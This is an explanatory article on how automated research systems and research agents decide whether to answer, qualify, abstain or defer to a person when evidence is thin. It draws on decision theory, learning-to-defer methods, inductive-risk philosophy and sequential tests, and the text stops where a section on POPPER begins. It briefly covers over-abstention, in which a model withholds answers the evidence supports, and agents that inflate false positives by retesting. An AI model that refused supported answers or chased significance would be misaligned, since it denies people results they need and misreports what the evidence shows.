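# Abstention and deferral by automated research systems when evidence is insufficient

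## What does it mean for a research system to abstain or defer?

An automated research system is software, with or without laboratory robots, that runs experiments or analyses and draws conclusions from them. Such systems now design studies, analyse data, review literature and write up results with little human involvement. Some of their investigations end without enough evidence to settle the question. The system can then name the most likely answer anyway, abstain by declining to give a conclusion because the evidence does not support one, or defer by passing the decision and the evidence so far to a person.

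### The systems

A research agent is an automated research system built on a language model. It works over many steps, using tools to search the literature and to write and run code, then reading the output and changing its plan. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an agent called The AI Scientist, which generates ideas for machine-learning research, runs the experiments, analyses the data, writes the manuscript and peer-reviews the result. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of human review at a workshop of a major conference. People usually supply the starting point. Kosmos, one of the agents surveyed in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), receives curated data and an objective, then investigates for twelve hours before reporting. During that time, a weak early inference can become the basis of later ones.

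Other systems work on physical samples. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses the name "self-driving laboratory" only for automation that also chooses the next experiment from the results of the last. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) describe a current example from Toronto in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. An agent took measurements on a plate of 28 small wells that tested six oxidants, each in four amounts, for making an organic dye. People designed and prepared the plate and approved limits on what the agent could do. The agent decided what to measure next, interpreted the spectra and picked wells to repeat.

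The results from this one plate supported some conclusions more firmly than others. Potassium permanganate clearly produced the most dye. Two wells yielded no usable data, and the agent flagged them as possible failed sample transfers. In the weakest conditions, an impurity overlapped with the dye's signal, so the agent reported those amounts as upper bounds. Three other oxidants gave roughly 7 to 8% of permanganate's response, with a measurement uncertainty of about 13% of each value, so Liu and colleagues concluded that these three could not be reliably ranked against one another.

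Automated experiment platforms do narrower work at much larger scale. The music-streaming company Spotify has a platform called Confidence, which runs tests in which some users see a changed version of the product while others see the old one. According to Spotify's *Beyond Winning*, close to 300 of the company's teams were running such experiments regularly by the end of 2022. The platform checks each test for faults and compares the results across many metrics. In September 2026 Spotify introduced Confidence Agent, an AI collaborator that works with a team's experiments, metrics and project documents, so experiment platforms are becoming more like research agents.

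### What a system can return

Besides a plain conclusion, a system can return a qualified conclusion, a report that the result is inconclusive, a request for more data, or a referral to a person. *CivicBench* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 data-analysis tasks to show how the first few differ in practice. The tasks draw on public records from Austin, Boston, Chicago and San Francisco, mostly residents' requests for city services, together with weather, boundary and population data. Wu, Liang and colleagues fixed the correct type of response for each task before they wrote the question.

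In 122 tasks the correct response is a direct answer, because the records support the claim as the question frames it. Another 254 call for a qualified answer, which gives the computed result and states what it does not show. One task, for example, asks which San Francisco districts had the largest changes in water and sewer requests between 2024 and 2025. A correct response reports the changes and states that the records do not explain them. The remaining 24 tasks call for what Wu and colleagues term an evidence-scope-aware refusal, because the data lack a category or time resolution that the question needs, such as hourly figures when the tables hold daily ones. The system has to identify the gap and return the most detailed alternative the data support, so a bare "I cannot answer" is not scored as a correct refusal.

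Wu and colleagues report that the wording of a CivicBench question alone perfectly predicts which type of response is correct. A system could therefore learn when to refuse without opening a file, although it would still need the data to find the right numbers. This makes the benchmark more useful for its categories than as proof that a system can recognise insufficient evidence.

Wu and colleagues also built a memory system for agents. At each step, the agent chooses whether to continue, answer, answer with a qualification or refuse. Continuing amounts to requesting more data from its own tools, and none of the four options hands the question to a person. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes Brain Researcher, a platform for analysing brain scans that does send unresolved cases to a human expert. Its review stage accepts, qualifies, revises, blocks, rejects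 or defers each candidate claim.

Some referrals concern permission rather than evidence. When the Toronto agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had enabled it to act, the software blocked the attempt, and the agent posted the request for the researcher to approve. The agent would have needed that permission however good its data were.

A research system also needs to keep "inconclusive" separate from other results. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that compares a published analysis with alternative versions of it. The model must return "inconclusive" when the run or the evidence cannot support a verdict and "unavailable" when the required data or settings do not exist, and it may not change either into another result. Without that rule, the model could easily record a crashed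 analysis as "conclusion unchanged", which would count as support for the original paper.

### A null result and an inconclusive one

Confusion of this sort is most common with results that are "not significant". Suppose a researcher tests a teaching method, and the smallest effect that matters is 2 points on an exam. One experiment gives an estimate of 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 1.4. Another gives an estimate of 3 points, with an interval from −4 to 10. Both intervals include zero, so both results are "not significant" by a standard test.

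The interval from −0.8 to 1.4 rules out an effect of 2 points or more in either direction. This is an informative null result, one precise enough to exclude any effect large enough to matter, so a system that reports "no useful effect" is giving a conclusion. The interval from −4 to 10 is inconclusive because it is compatible with no effect, a large benefit or real harm. A system would be wrong to report "no effect" in this case, and also wrong to report a 3-point gain because 3 is the best estimate.

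Two properties of a test help explain the difference. The false positive rate, or Type I error rate, is how often a test indicates an effect when there is none. At the usual 5% threshold, 200 tests of methods that do nothing would produce about 10 false positives. Power is how often a test detects an effect that is there. If the method really raised scores by 2 points, an experiment as precise as the first would detect it about 95% of the time, and one as precise as the second about 9% of the time. Both experiments have the same false positive rate, so a system that checks only for significance cannot distinguish them. Because intervals narrow with the square root of the number of observations, the second experiment would need about 40 times as much data to be as precise as the first.

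King writes that in automated science, a negative result means something only if the experiment was sensitive enough to detect the predicted effect, and that "inconclusive results should remain explicitly inconclusive." He adds that the system should identify what further measurement, replication or precision would resolve the question. This matters because it gives somebody a plan to act on when the system abstains.

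Spotify already sorts its experiments this way. A test that finds no effect counts as "neutral but informative" if it had enough power to detect one, and as "unpowered" if it did not. If even one relevant metric lacks power, Spotify counts a neutral experiment as uninformative. In the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments, around 12% of tests find an improvement, while around 64% produce a result that can guide a decision. Most of the useful results are therefore informative nulls or detected harms.

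The system depends on an honest choice of the smallest effect that matters. Spotify points out that a team could make more tests look informative by raising the effect size the tests are designed to detect. In the teaching example, someone who decided after seeing the result that only effects above 12 points matter could call the interval from −4 to 10 an informative null.

### How evidence falls short

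The familiar problem is too little data, which more of the same data will usually fix. Other problems with the evidence need different responses, so a system that can report only "insufficient evidence" leaves out the most useful information, which is the kind of problem it found.

King notes, for example, that a value may be missing because an instrument failed, a participant withdrew or a sample fell below the detection limit, and that each reason implies a different interpretation. A sample below the limit still provides information, since its true value must be low. Replacing that value with zero invents a measurement, and deleting it discards that information. The upper bounds in the Toronto experiment avoid both errors.

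Sometimes the data are plentiful but cannot identify the cause. City service requests record what residents report, so a rise in complaints about water in one district may mean that the pipes are leaking more or that people there have become more willing to complain. Another million complaints would not show which explanation is right. A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory that makes inorganic materials, had a similar problem. Its results relied on X-ray diffraction, which identifies a crystal by the pattern of X-rays it scatters. After other scientists raised concerns, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues re-analysed the patterns by hand in *Author Correction*, a correction to their 2023 *Nature* paper. They confirmed 36 of the system's 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive from diffraction alone. For those four compounds, the system should have requested a different kind of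 measurement instead of reporting success.

Sources can also conflict. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) sets out a procedure for checking AI-produced results that sends a claim to a person when the checking tools disagree. Counting the sources on each side is a poor substitute for human review because, as King points out, ten papers that analyse the same dataset are not ten independent confirmations.

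Failed instruments are harder to notice because a failure can look like a finding. A well shows no dye if the reaction did not work, but also if the sample was never added. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) lists drifting instruments and ageing reagents among the causes of trouble in these laboratories, and these affect results more gradually. King's remedy is to test the equipment, for instance by running a sample that should give a known response, so the best next experiment may have nothing to do with the hypothesis.

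Finally, the analysis may lie beyond the system's competence. King argues that a system should recognise when a problem falls outside its validated domain, and should then ask for human help or independent verification. The evidence may be good enough for a specialist with the right method to settle the question. Deferral then makes more sense than abstention, because a report of "inconclusive" would wrongly suggest that nobody could answer.

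### Measuring a system that can hold back

A single accuracy figure is not enough to describe a system that can decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and accuracy when answering is the share of those answers that are correct. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark on Arctic science, calls the second measure "reliable accuracy". *MuninAI* (2026), which presents an agent framework for small research groups, instead reports the error rate among answers, which it calls "selective risk".

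Two hypothetical systems face the same 100 questions. One answers 60 and gets 54 right, while the other answers all 100 and gets 75 right.

| | Answers 60 | Answers all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 54 | 75 |
| Wrong | 6 | 25 |
| Withheld | 40 | 0 |
| Coverage | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy when answering | 90% | 75% |
| Ordinary accuracy | 54% | 75% |

Ordinary accuracy ranks the second system well ahead because it counts a withheld answer as wrong. Yet the second system gives 25 wrong answers, while the first gives only 6. Suppose both systems give identical answers to the 60 questions the first one attempts. The second system then gets 21 of the remaining 40 right and 19 wrong, so its whole advantage in accuracy comes from questions it gets right only slightly more than half the time. Whether those 21 answers are worth having depends on how much harm the 19 errors would do.

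The first system may still have been wrong to abstain, because some of those 40 questions may have had sufficient evidence. Declining to answer them would be over-abstention. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* checks for this by including multiple-choice questions with no valid option and measuring what share of a model's abstentions fall on them. A model that abstains on every question scores poorly because many of its abstentions fall on questions that had a valid option.

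*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests AI scientists in simulated versions of real laboratories. It counts a report as wrong if the report leaves a main question undetermined when the simulation's hidden truth settles it. This seems fair if the system could have run an experiment to find the answer and did not, but it would be unfair if no available experiment could have revealed it.

To decide which answers to withhold, a system needs some measure of how sure it should be of each one. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence turn out to be true. King prefers a cautious system with accurate probabilities to an overconfident one with the same average accuracy. But calibration alone is not enough. If the second system above attached 75% confidence to every one of its 100 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated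 overall, but its confidence would not help anyone find the 25 that are wrong.

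## When is it better to withhold a conclusion than to give the most likely one?

In the example above, the cautious system withheld answers to 40 questions, and the other system got 21 of them right and 19 wrong. Suppose each error causes a loss of 10 units, in money or in harm, and each withheld answer causes a loss of 1 because a person then has to look into the question. The total loss is 40 from withholding and 190 from guessing, so the cautious system did better. If each withheld answer causes a loss of 5, the total from withholding rises to 200 and guessing is better. The two policies break even when the loss from a withheld answer is 4.75, a little under half the loss from an error.

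### Weighing an error against a blank

Chow worked out the rule for a single case in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition, where a machine sorts inputs into categories. A system abstains when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. Researchers in that field call abstaining the "reject option", and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* restates Chow's rule.

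Let p be the probability that the leading answer is right, e the cost of an error and c the cost of not answering. A right answer costs nothing. The system is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering costs (1 − p) × e on average. It should answer only if (1 − p) × e < c, which is the same as

p > 1 − c/e.

Suppose a wrong answer loses 10 points and referring the question to a reviewer who is never wrong loses 1. The system should then answer only when it is more than 90% sure. If it is 95% sure, answering loses 0.5 points on average, so it should answer. If it is 80% sure, answering loses 2 points on average, so it should refer the question.

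Reviewers make mistakes too. If the reviewer errs in 5% of cases, the expected loss from referral is 1 for the review plus 5% of 10, or 1.5, and the threshold for answering falls to 85%. The 5% is only an illustration, but in general, the less reliable the reviewer, the more often the system should answer for itself.

The rule needs less information than the formula suggests. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers, in which the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for not answering. The system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and withholds an answer in between. Whether the probability is 88% or 96% makes no difference, so the system only has to determine which of these three ranges it falls in.

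An error must carry a larger penalty than a blank, and a blank a larger penalty than a right answer, as *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) requires. If a benchmark gives blanks and wrong answers the same score, the confidence needed to justify an answer drops to zero, and guessing is always the best policy. The penalty for a blank can also differ between questions, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) treats it as varying from case to case. For example, consulting a reviewer who is already in the laboratory is less of a burden than finding one at the weekend.

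The threshold works only if the system's probabilities are accurate. The same is true of Chow's method for calculating a system's error rate from the share of cases it rejects at each threshold. If the system's 92% figures are right, 8% of the answers it gives at that level will be wrong, and nobody has to check them to find out. But a system that states 95% confidence and is right only 80% of the time clears the 90% threshold and loses 2 per answer on average, twice the loss from a flawless review. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), exact knowledge of these probabilities is impossible in practice. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* adds that they are especially hard to estimate with deep neural networks.

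### When another experiment is the better choice

Unlike an image classifier, a research system can often collect more evidence before it answers. Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 points. Naming the first hypothesis is wrong 55% of the time, so the average penalty is 5.5 points. A further experiment carries a penalty of 0.4 points and would raise the probability of the leading hypothesis, whichever that turns out to be, to 0.92 on average. Running the experiment before naming a hypothesis would therefore reduce the average total penalty to 1.2 points.

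The possible outcomes can differ usefully even when the average stays the same. Suppose the experiment gives a clear result 80% of the time, leaving the leading hypothesis with a probability of 0.98, and an unclear result 20% of the time, leaving it at 0.68. The average is still 0.92, but the system can now answer after a clear result and refer the question after an unclear one.

| Option | Calculation | Average cost |
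|---|---|---|
| Name the leading hypothesis now | 10 × 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Refer to a reviewer who errs 5% of the time | 1 + 10 × 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Run the experiment, then always answer | 0.4 + 10 × 0.08 | 1.2 |
| Refer to a flawless reviewer | 1 | 1.0 |
| Run the experiment, answer if clear, otherwise refer to the reviewer who errs 5% of the time | 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.5 | 0.86 |

Running the experiment and then answering has a lower expected loss than answering now or referring the question to the fallible reviewer, but a higher one than referring it to a flawless reviewer. Running the experiment with the option to refer the question afterward has the lowest expected loss of all.

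The same arithmetic limits how much the system should spend on evidence. If the best alternative is referral at 1.5, an experiment is worth at most 1.5, because even a perfect one could save no more than that. An experiment is worth nothing if no result would change what the system does next. If the new data could raise the probability of the leading hypothesis only to 0.60, the system would still refer the question, and the 0.4 spent on the experiment would be wasted unless the data helped the reviewer.

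### Who is more likely to be right on this case?

A system can be unsure because the evidence is ambiguous or because it misinterprets the evidence. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) rewrites Chow's rule, for one common measure of error, in terms of the gap between the system's probabilities and the best probabilities the evidence allows. If the gap is small and the case is still uncertain, the natural remedy is another experiment, but if the gap is large, someone else may be able to settle the question from the same data. The system cannot observe this gap directly, but it can learn from how an expert has handled similar cases.

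Learning to defer is a family of methods built on that idea. Chow's rule with a fixed penalty for referral treats every case as equally easy for the reviewer, but a system that learns to defer compares its own chance of being right on each case with the expert's. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier to predict and a rejector to decide whether to pass the case to the expert. The training needs only samples of the expert's decisions and is based on the combined loss of the machine and the expert. Because that loss is hard to minimise directly, they replace it with a smoother one that leads to the same decisions when there is enough data.

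A system that decides whether to defer by its confidence alone can then choose wrongly. Suppose a quick look from a specialist adds a loss of 0.2 and an error still adds a loss of 10. If a system is 92% sure which crystal produced an X-ray pattern, and the specialist is right about such patterns 99% of the time, the expected loss is 0.8 for answering and 0.3 for deferring, so the system should defer. If the system is instead 60% sure which of two noisy effects is larger, and a specialist who sees the same noisy numbers would be right 55% of the time, the expected loss is 4 for answering and 4.7 for deferring, so the system should answer if those are the only options. If it can also report "inconclusive" at a loss of 1, it should do that instead. Comparing the system with the specialist shows which of them should answer, but not whether the evidence supports an answer from anyone.

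The method also depends on a record of the expert's past decisions. A laboratory that classifies thousands of similar spectra can build such a record, but a new scientific question may have no comparable cases, and the reviewer's chance of being right is then as uncertain as the system's. The available reviewers also change over time, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses this problem.

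### A published claim

In all these examples, somebody knows how serious an error would be, but the writer of a research paper usually does not, because others will use the claim for purposes the writer never hears about. Philosophers argued in the 1950s over what scientists should do in this position.

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make value judgements as part of their work, because they accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Chow's rule quantifies this idea by setting a higher threshold when errors are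 worse. Rudner also concluded that scientists who ignore the fact that they make value judgements make them haphazardly.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used the same reasoning against Rudner's premise. His main example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus, which a physician wants to give to a child and a veterinarian wants to give to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a single verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" cannot serve both. A threshold set for the most dangerous use would be too strict for every less dangerous one. Jeffrey therefore argued that scientists should supply probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses. The physician and the veterinarian can then each weigh the same probability against the consequences of a mistake in their own case.

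A strong objection to abstention in published work is that it applies one threshold to every reader. Chow's threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is relative to no answer, and readers may differ on that. If a system reports probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 for three hypotheses, each reader can decide whether the leading one is likely enough to act on. Someone choosing which hypothesis to test first in a cheap assay could reasonably start with the one at 0.45, but would have no basis for that choice if the system reported only "inconclusive".

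Rudner anticipated the view that scientists should only assign probabilities. He argued that this still involves accepting hypotheses, because a scientist who determines that a probability is 0.45 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.45. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, although he counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest difficulties for his position. He also conceded that his view presupposes a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities, and that it does not resemble ordinary science, where textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

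*How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, by Henschen, examines two arguments in defense of Rudner's conclusion. Douglas argues that Jeffrey's reply leads to an endless series of probabilities about probabilities. She and Wilholt also argue that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses because they are responsible for what people do with the results. Henschen finds both arguments unsuccessful and holds that scientists should accept hypotheses only hypothetically, if at all. A research system could apply this by stating the uses for which its evidence is good enough. At 80% confidence, for example, it could state that the evidence suffices wherever a wrong answer would do less than five times as much harm as no answer.

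Isaac Levi took a third position. He agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses but denied that accepting one means choosing to act on it (Audi, 1982, *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*). Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, also points out that a judgement that a hypothesis is probable is neither true nor false. Someone who reports only probabilities therefore never gives an answer that could turn out to be mistaken.

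Levi treats suspending judgement as one option to compare with the others. An inquirer wants to avoid error but also wants information. Anyone who cared only about avoiding error would never conclude anything, because the least informative statement, such as "one of these three hypotheses is true", is always the least likely to be wrong. Giving the most likely answer therefore only makes sense after somebody has ruled out the vaguer answers.

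To balance the two aims, Levi represents the inquirer's boldness with a number q between 0 and 1. The inquirer rejects a hypothesis if its probability is below q × M, where M measures how much information the inquirer would gain by ruling it out, and concludes that one of the remaining hypotheses is true. If three hypotheses are equally informative, M is 1/3 for each.

Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, illustrates the rule with a liquid that will turn red, white or blue, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At q = 0.3, the rejection threshold is 0.10, so the inquirer rejects white and blue and concludes "red". At q = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.07, so the inquirer rejects only blue and concludes "red or white".

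If the three hypotheses at 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 are equally informative, Levi's rule never justifies naming the first alone. Even at q = 1, the boldest setting, the rejection threshold is only 0.33, so the inquirer can reject the third hypothesis but has to keep the second. At q = 0.6 or below, the inquirer keeps all three and suspends judgement completely.

Olsson objects that "red or white" does not really answer the question "what colour is it?", since a person who learns this will keep investigating. He suggests that it answers a more modest question, "what is the strongest conclusion that the present evidence permits?" An interim research report should answer that question, and the Toronto agent's partial ranking of oxidants is an example of such an answer.

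Although Jeffrey and Levi disagree, a published paper can combine their positions by giving the probabilities for readers who have decisions to make and stating the strongest partial conclusion for those who want to know what it established. Neither position supports presenting the hypothesis with probability 0.45 as the paper's finding.

### A choice between two product versions

Partial conclusions are less useful to a team that has to release something on Monday. Suppose it has two versions of a sign-up page that cost the same to run. A test estimates that the new page brings 3 more sign-ups per thousand visitors, with a 95% interval from −4 to 10. The figures are the same as in the teaching experiment, so the result is again inconclusive.

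The team should still choose the new page. If it knew nothing about the two versions beforehand, the new one has about an 80% chance of being better. Choosing the old page because the result was "not significant" would mean preferring the option with a 20% chance of being better, and it would save nothing.

In *The irrelevance of inference*, the health economist Karl Claxton (1999) proposed a decision-making approach to evaluating health technologies. In *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001) separate the choice of treatment now from the question of whether to collect more information for future choices. They argue that the choice of treatment should be based on expected utility, the average benefit with each outcome weighted by its probability. In their view, the only valid reason to describe the uncertainty is to work out what further research would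 be worth.

The sign-up page shows why choosing a version and deciding whether to keep testing are separate decisions. Choosing the new version now gives the best expected result, but there is a 20% chance that it is worse. Finding out which version is better before choosing would gain about 0.4 sign-ups per thousand visitors on average. That is about 20 sign-ups for a page that will have 50,000 more visitors, which may not justify another week of testing, but about 20,000 for a page that will have 50 million. The uncertainty and the best immediate choice are the same in both cases, but the second team has a much better reason to continue the experiment.

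Claxton extended the idea to drug regulation, which relies on trials that reach a set level of significance and power. In a second paper, Claxton (1999) proposes judging whether evidence is sufficient by how much it would be worth to remove all uncertainty (the value of perfect information) and to have the results of a study of a given size (the value of sample information).

Significance can also mislead in favour of a change. In *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, Gelman (2024) considers an innovation that costs $10,000 to adopt. Before the study, its expected benefit is zero, with a standard deviation of $100,000. If the study's standard error is also $100,000, the expected benefit after the study is half the estimate, so adoption makes sense when the estimate exceeds $20,000. If the standard error is $10,000, the estimate only has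 to exceed $10,100.

An estimate of $50,000 with a standard error of $100,000 is far from statistically significant, but Gelman's rule favors adoption because the expected benefit of $25,000 is well above the $10,000 cost. An estimate of $5,000 with a standard error of $1,000 is highly significant, yet adoption would lose about $5,000. The significance test gives the wrong recommendation in both cases because it leaves out the cost.

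These calculations depend on what the team believed beforehand. If most changes to a product do nothing, the expected gain from the new page is smaller than 3 sign-ups per thousand. If most changes make things worse, the old page could even be the better choice. Claxton's argument also depends on the team having to choose now. If the team would lose little by waiting another week, it should include waiting as an option and consider how hard the choice would be to reverse later.

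Jeffrey's advice works well here because the team needs only the probability and the expected gain. Levi's distinction between accepting and acting also helps, since the team can release the new version of the page without believing that it is better. In this case, a research system should therefore recommend the new version and separately report that the difference remains inconclusive. If it records only "new version better", the next team may treat a reasonable bet as an established effect.

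### A safety test

In a safety test, the two errors are rarely equally harmful. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to calling a dangerous product safe, 5 to calling a safe product dangerous, and 1 to a review that makes no errors.

| Probability that the product is safe | Cost of answering "safe" | Cost of answering "unsafe" | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 1 |
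| 95% | 5 | 4.75 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 |

The system should answer "unsafe" when the probability of safety is below 20%, "safe" when it is above 99%, and refer the case to a reviewer when it is in between. At 95%, the most likely conclusion, "safe", has the worst expected result of the three options. If somebody had to decide without a reviewer, Claxton's principle would favour treating the product as unsafe, even though there is only a 5% chance that it is. The argument for a forced choice therefore supports the action with the best expected result, which may be the opposite of the most likely conclusion.

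The exact costs of errors are often unknown. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* presents a method that works without them. It sets two limits on how often a system may abstain, then makes the system separate the two classes as well as possible. This is practical when a safety team knows how many cases it can review each week. But someone has to choose the limits, and a tight limit forces the system to decide cases that it would have sent to a person if errors had been assigned a higher cost.

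Levi's distinction matters more here than it does for the sign-up page. In Audi's version of the drug example, a scientist may accept that a drug is not toxic but still want to test that claim further and refuse to support the drug's general use. The same scientist might take the drug in a life-or-death emergency. Audi also allows that a scientist may rate the evidence for a hypothesis at 0.85 and still suspend judgement on it. A safety system could likewise record that a product is probably safe but withhold approval.

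Withholding a verdict also has consequences, however. If a product stays off the market until somebody shows that it is safe, a verdict of "inconclusive" protects the public and delays a useful product. If it stays on sale until somebody shows that it is dangerous, "inconclusive" has the same practical effect as "safe". The product may then do harm in the meantime, and that harm could far outweigh the cost of a review.

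Reporting a probability solves part of this problem, since a regulator given a figure of 95% can weigh the consequences of error for itself. But the people or software that produced the figure may already have made choices about safety. Henschen describes Douglas's example of laboratory rats exposed to dioxins, where pathologists examine liver tissue for cancer. Classifying every borderline sample as harmless makes dioxins look less toxic than they may be, while classifying them all as cancerous makes dioxins look more toxic. Henschen proposes calculating both extremes and reporting them as bounds. An automated system can easily do this by running the analysis twice, and if both results fall on the same side of the regulator's threshold, the borderline samples do not affect the decision.

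Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, goes further than Henschen. She argues that science advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, however they report their results. A safety system is close to being such an adviser. Giving a regulator a probability rightly leaves the final decision to the regulator, but someone must still explain how the system handled doubtful data.

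### When a reported probability is enough

A system doesn't need to abstain if it gives a well-calibrated probability, the reader receives it unchanged, and the reader knows how much harm an error would do. Each reader can then apply Chow's rule themselves. The product team could be in this position, as could a specialist who reads a full paper before planning an experiment.

Poor calibration harms both abstaining and reporting a probability, since a system also needs probabilities to decide when to abstain. But reporting requires better calibration. To abstain, a system only has to determine which side of a threshold a case falls on, while readers who face different consequences from an error need the probability to be accurate over its whole range. A system that reliably separates cases above 90% from those below can withhold sensibly even if the conclusions it rates at 97% are no more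 likely to be right than those it rates at 93%.

High thresholds are also hard to check. If a safety system claims 99% confidence but is right only 97% of the time, it still has about a one-in-five chance of making at most one error in a hundred such claims. A good record over a hundred claims is therefore weak evidence for the 99% figure. When errors would be serious enough to require such a threshold, a person should review the case unless the system has a much longer record on similar problems.

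Sometimes the evidence does not justify any single probability. Levi represents this with a set of probabilities and recommends choosing only among options that are best under at least one of them. Suppose the probability that an answer is right could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, and the threshold for answering is 90%. Answering is best at the top of that range and referring is best at the bottom, so Levi's rule permits both. Reporting the range, rather than a single figure such as 88%, shows the reader that the decision depends on something the system does not know.

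Readers may also drop the qualifier. The Australian Clinical Trials Alliance (ACTA, 2026) discusses a statement in a trial report that a treatment "did not improve clinical outcomes". A reader could take this to mean that the drug has no effect, although the trial had produced uncertain evidence of a potential benefit. ACTA attributes this kind of confusion to people expecting a certainty that trials cannot provide.

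ACTA's example is also a warning about abstention, because readers can mistake "inconclusive" for "no effect" as easily as they can mistake "80% likely" for "true". An automated system can best protect against these misreadings by writing a headline claim that doesn't overstate the evidence, even when read alone. It can put the probabilities and the interval next to that claim for readers who will use them.

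The risk is greater when another program will use the conclusion. If five steps in an automated investigation each pass on a conclusion that is 90% likely, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 59%. Audi describes an extreme version of this problem, the lottery paradox. Someone who accepts every statement with a probability of at least 0.999 must believe of each ticket in a fair 1,000-ticket lottery that it will lose, while also believing that one will win.

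Passing the probabilities forward avoids much of this. A planning program that receives 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 can choose an experiment to separate the first two hypotheses. If it receives only the name of the first, it will build on an idea that is probably false. When the next program can accept only one conclusion, the system should stop if the most likely one falls below a probability threshold, and ask for more evidence or a review. The threshold should take into account the time and resources that all the later work would require.

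## How can a statistical rule decide that the evidence is not enough?

A system that keeps testing until a result looks significant is more likely to report a false positive. Suppose it compares two treatments that do not differ. It collects data in equal batches, calculates a p-value after each batch and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. If the system tests the data once, its false positive rate is 5%. With five tests the rate rises to about 14%, and with twenty to about 25%. A system with no limit on the number of tests is certain to report a difference eventually.

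Running new tests raises the false positive rate faster than retesting one growing dataset, because the results are less correlated. Sargsyan calculates in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) that twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. A research agent can raise the rate without any dishonesty if it tries a second outcome or another subgroup because the first result was unclear, as a careful researcher might.

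The traditional safeguard is to fix the amount of data in advance and test once. But in the examples above, the best option was often to run another experiment and then decide. A system that works this way needs a rule that limits false positives however often it checks the data, and that determines when it should stop without a conclusion.

### Accept, reject or continue

The statistician Abraham Wald developed such a rule, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War. Suppose a reaction succeeds 50% of the time, and a chemist would switch to a new catalyst if it raised the rate to 70%. The test tracks the ratio of how well the 70% rate predicts the results so far to how well the 50% rate does. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each failure multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

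For a 5% false positive rate and 90% power, Wald's formulas set an upper limit of 0.90/0.05, or 18, and a lower limit of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. If the ratio reaches 18, the system concludes that the catalyst works. If it falls to 0.105, the system concludes that the catalyst does not raise the rate to 70%. If the ratio is between the two limits, the system runs another trial.

Nine successes in a row would reach the upper limit, and five failures in a row would reach the lower one. After 12 successes and 8 failures the ratio is 0.95, so the data favour neither rate and the system continues testing. The test takes about 30 trials on average if the catalyst works and about 25 if it does not. A test with a fixed number of trials and the same error rates would need about 50. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average when either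 of the two hypotheses is true.

Wald's test can continue for as long as the ratio stays between the limits, but a laboratory can run only so many trials. Suppose it can run 40, and the catalyst has succeeded in 17 of the first 30. The ratio is 0.40, and even ten more successes would raise it only to 11.5, which is below the upper limit. The system can no longer conclude that the catalyst works, so it may stop for futility. Clinical trials often use a looser version of this rule and stop when a positive result is unlikely but still possible. Stopping for futility cannot raise the false positive rate, because it only removes chances to claim an effect. It does reduce power somewhat if it ends tests that would have gone on to detect a real effect.

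A success rate of 17 in 30 has a 95% interval of about 39% to 73%, which includes both 50% and 70%. A system that stops here should therefore report that the result is inconclusive, not that the catalyst failed. It could instead use the remaining ten trials to try to rule out the 70% rate, since three failures in a row would take the ratio below the lower limit.

### How POPPER adds up evidence

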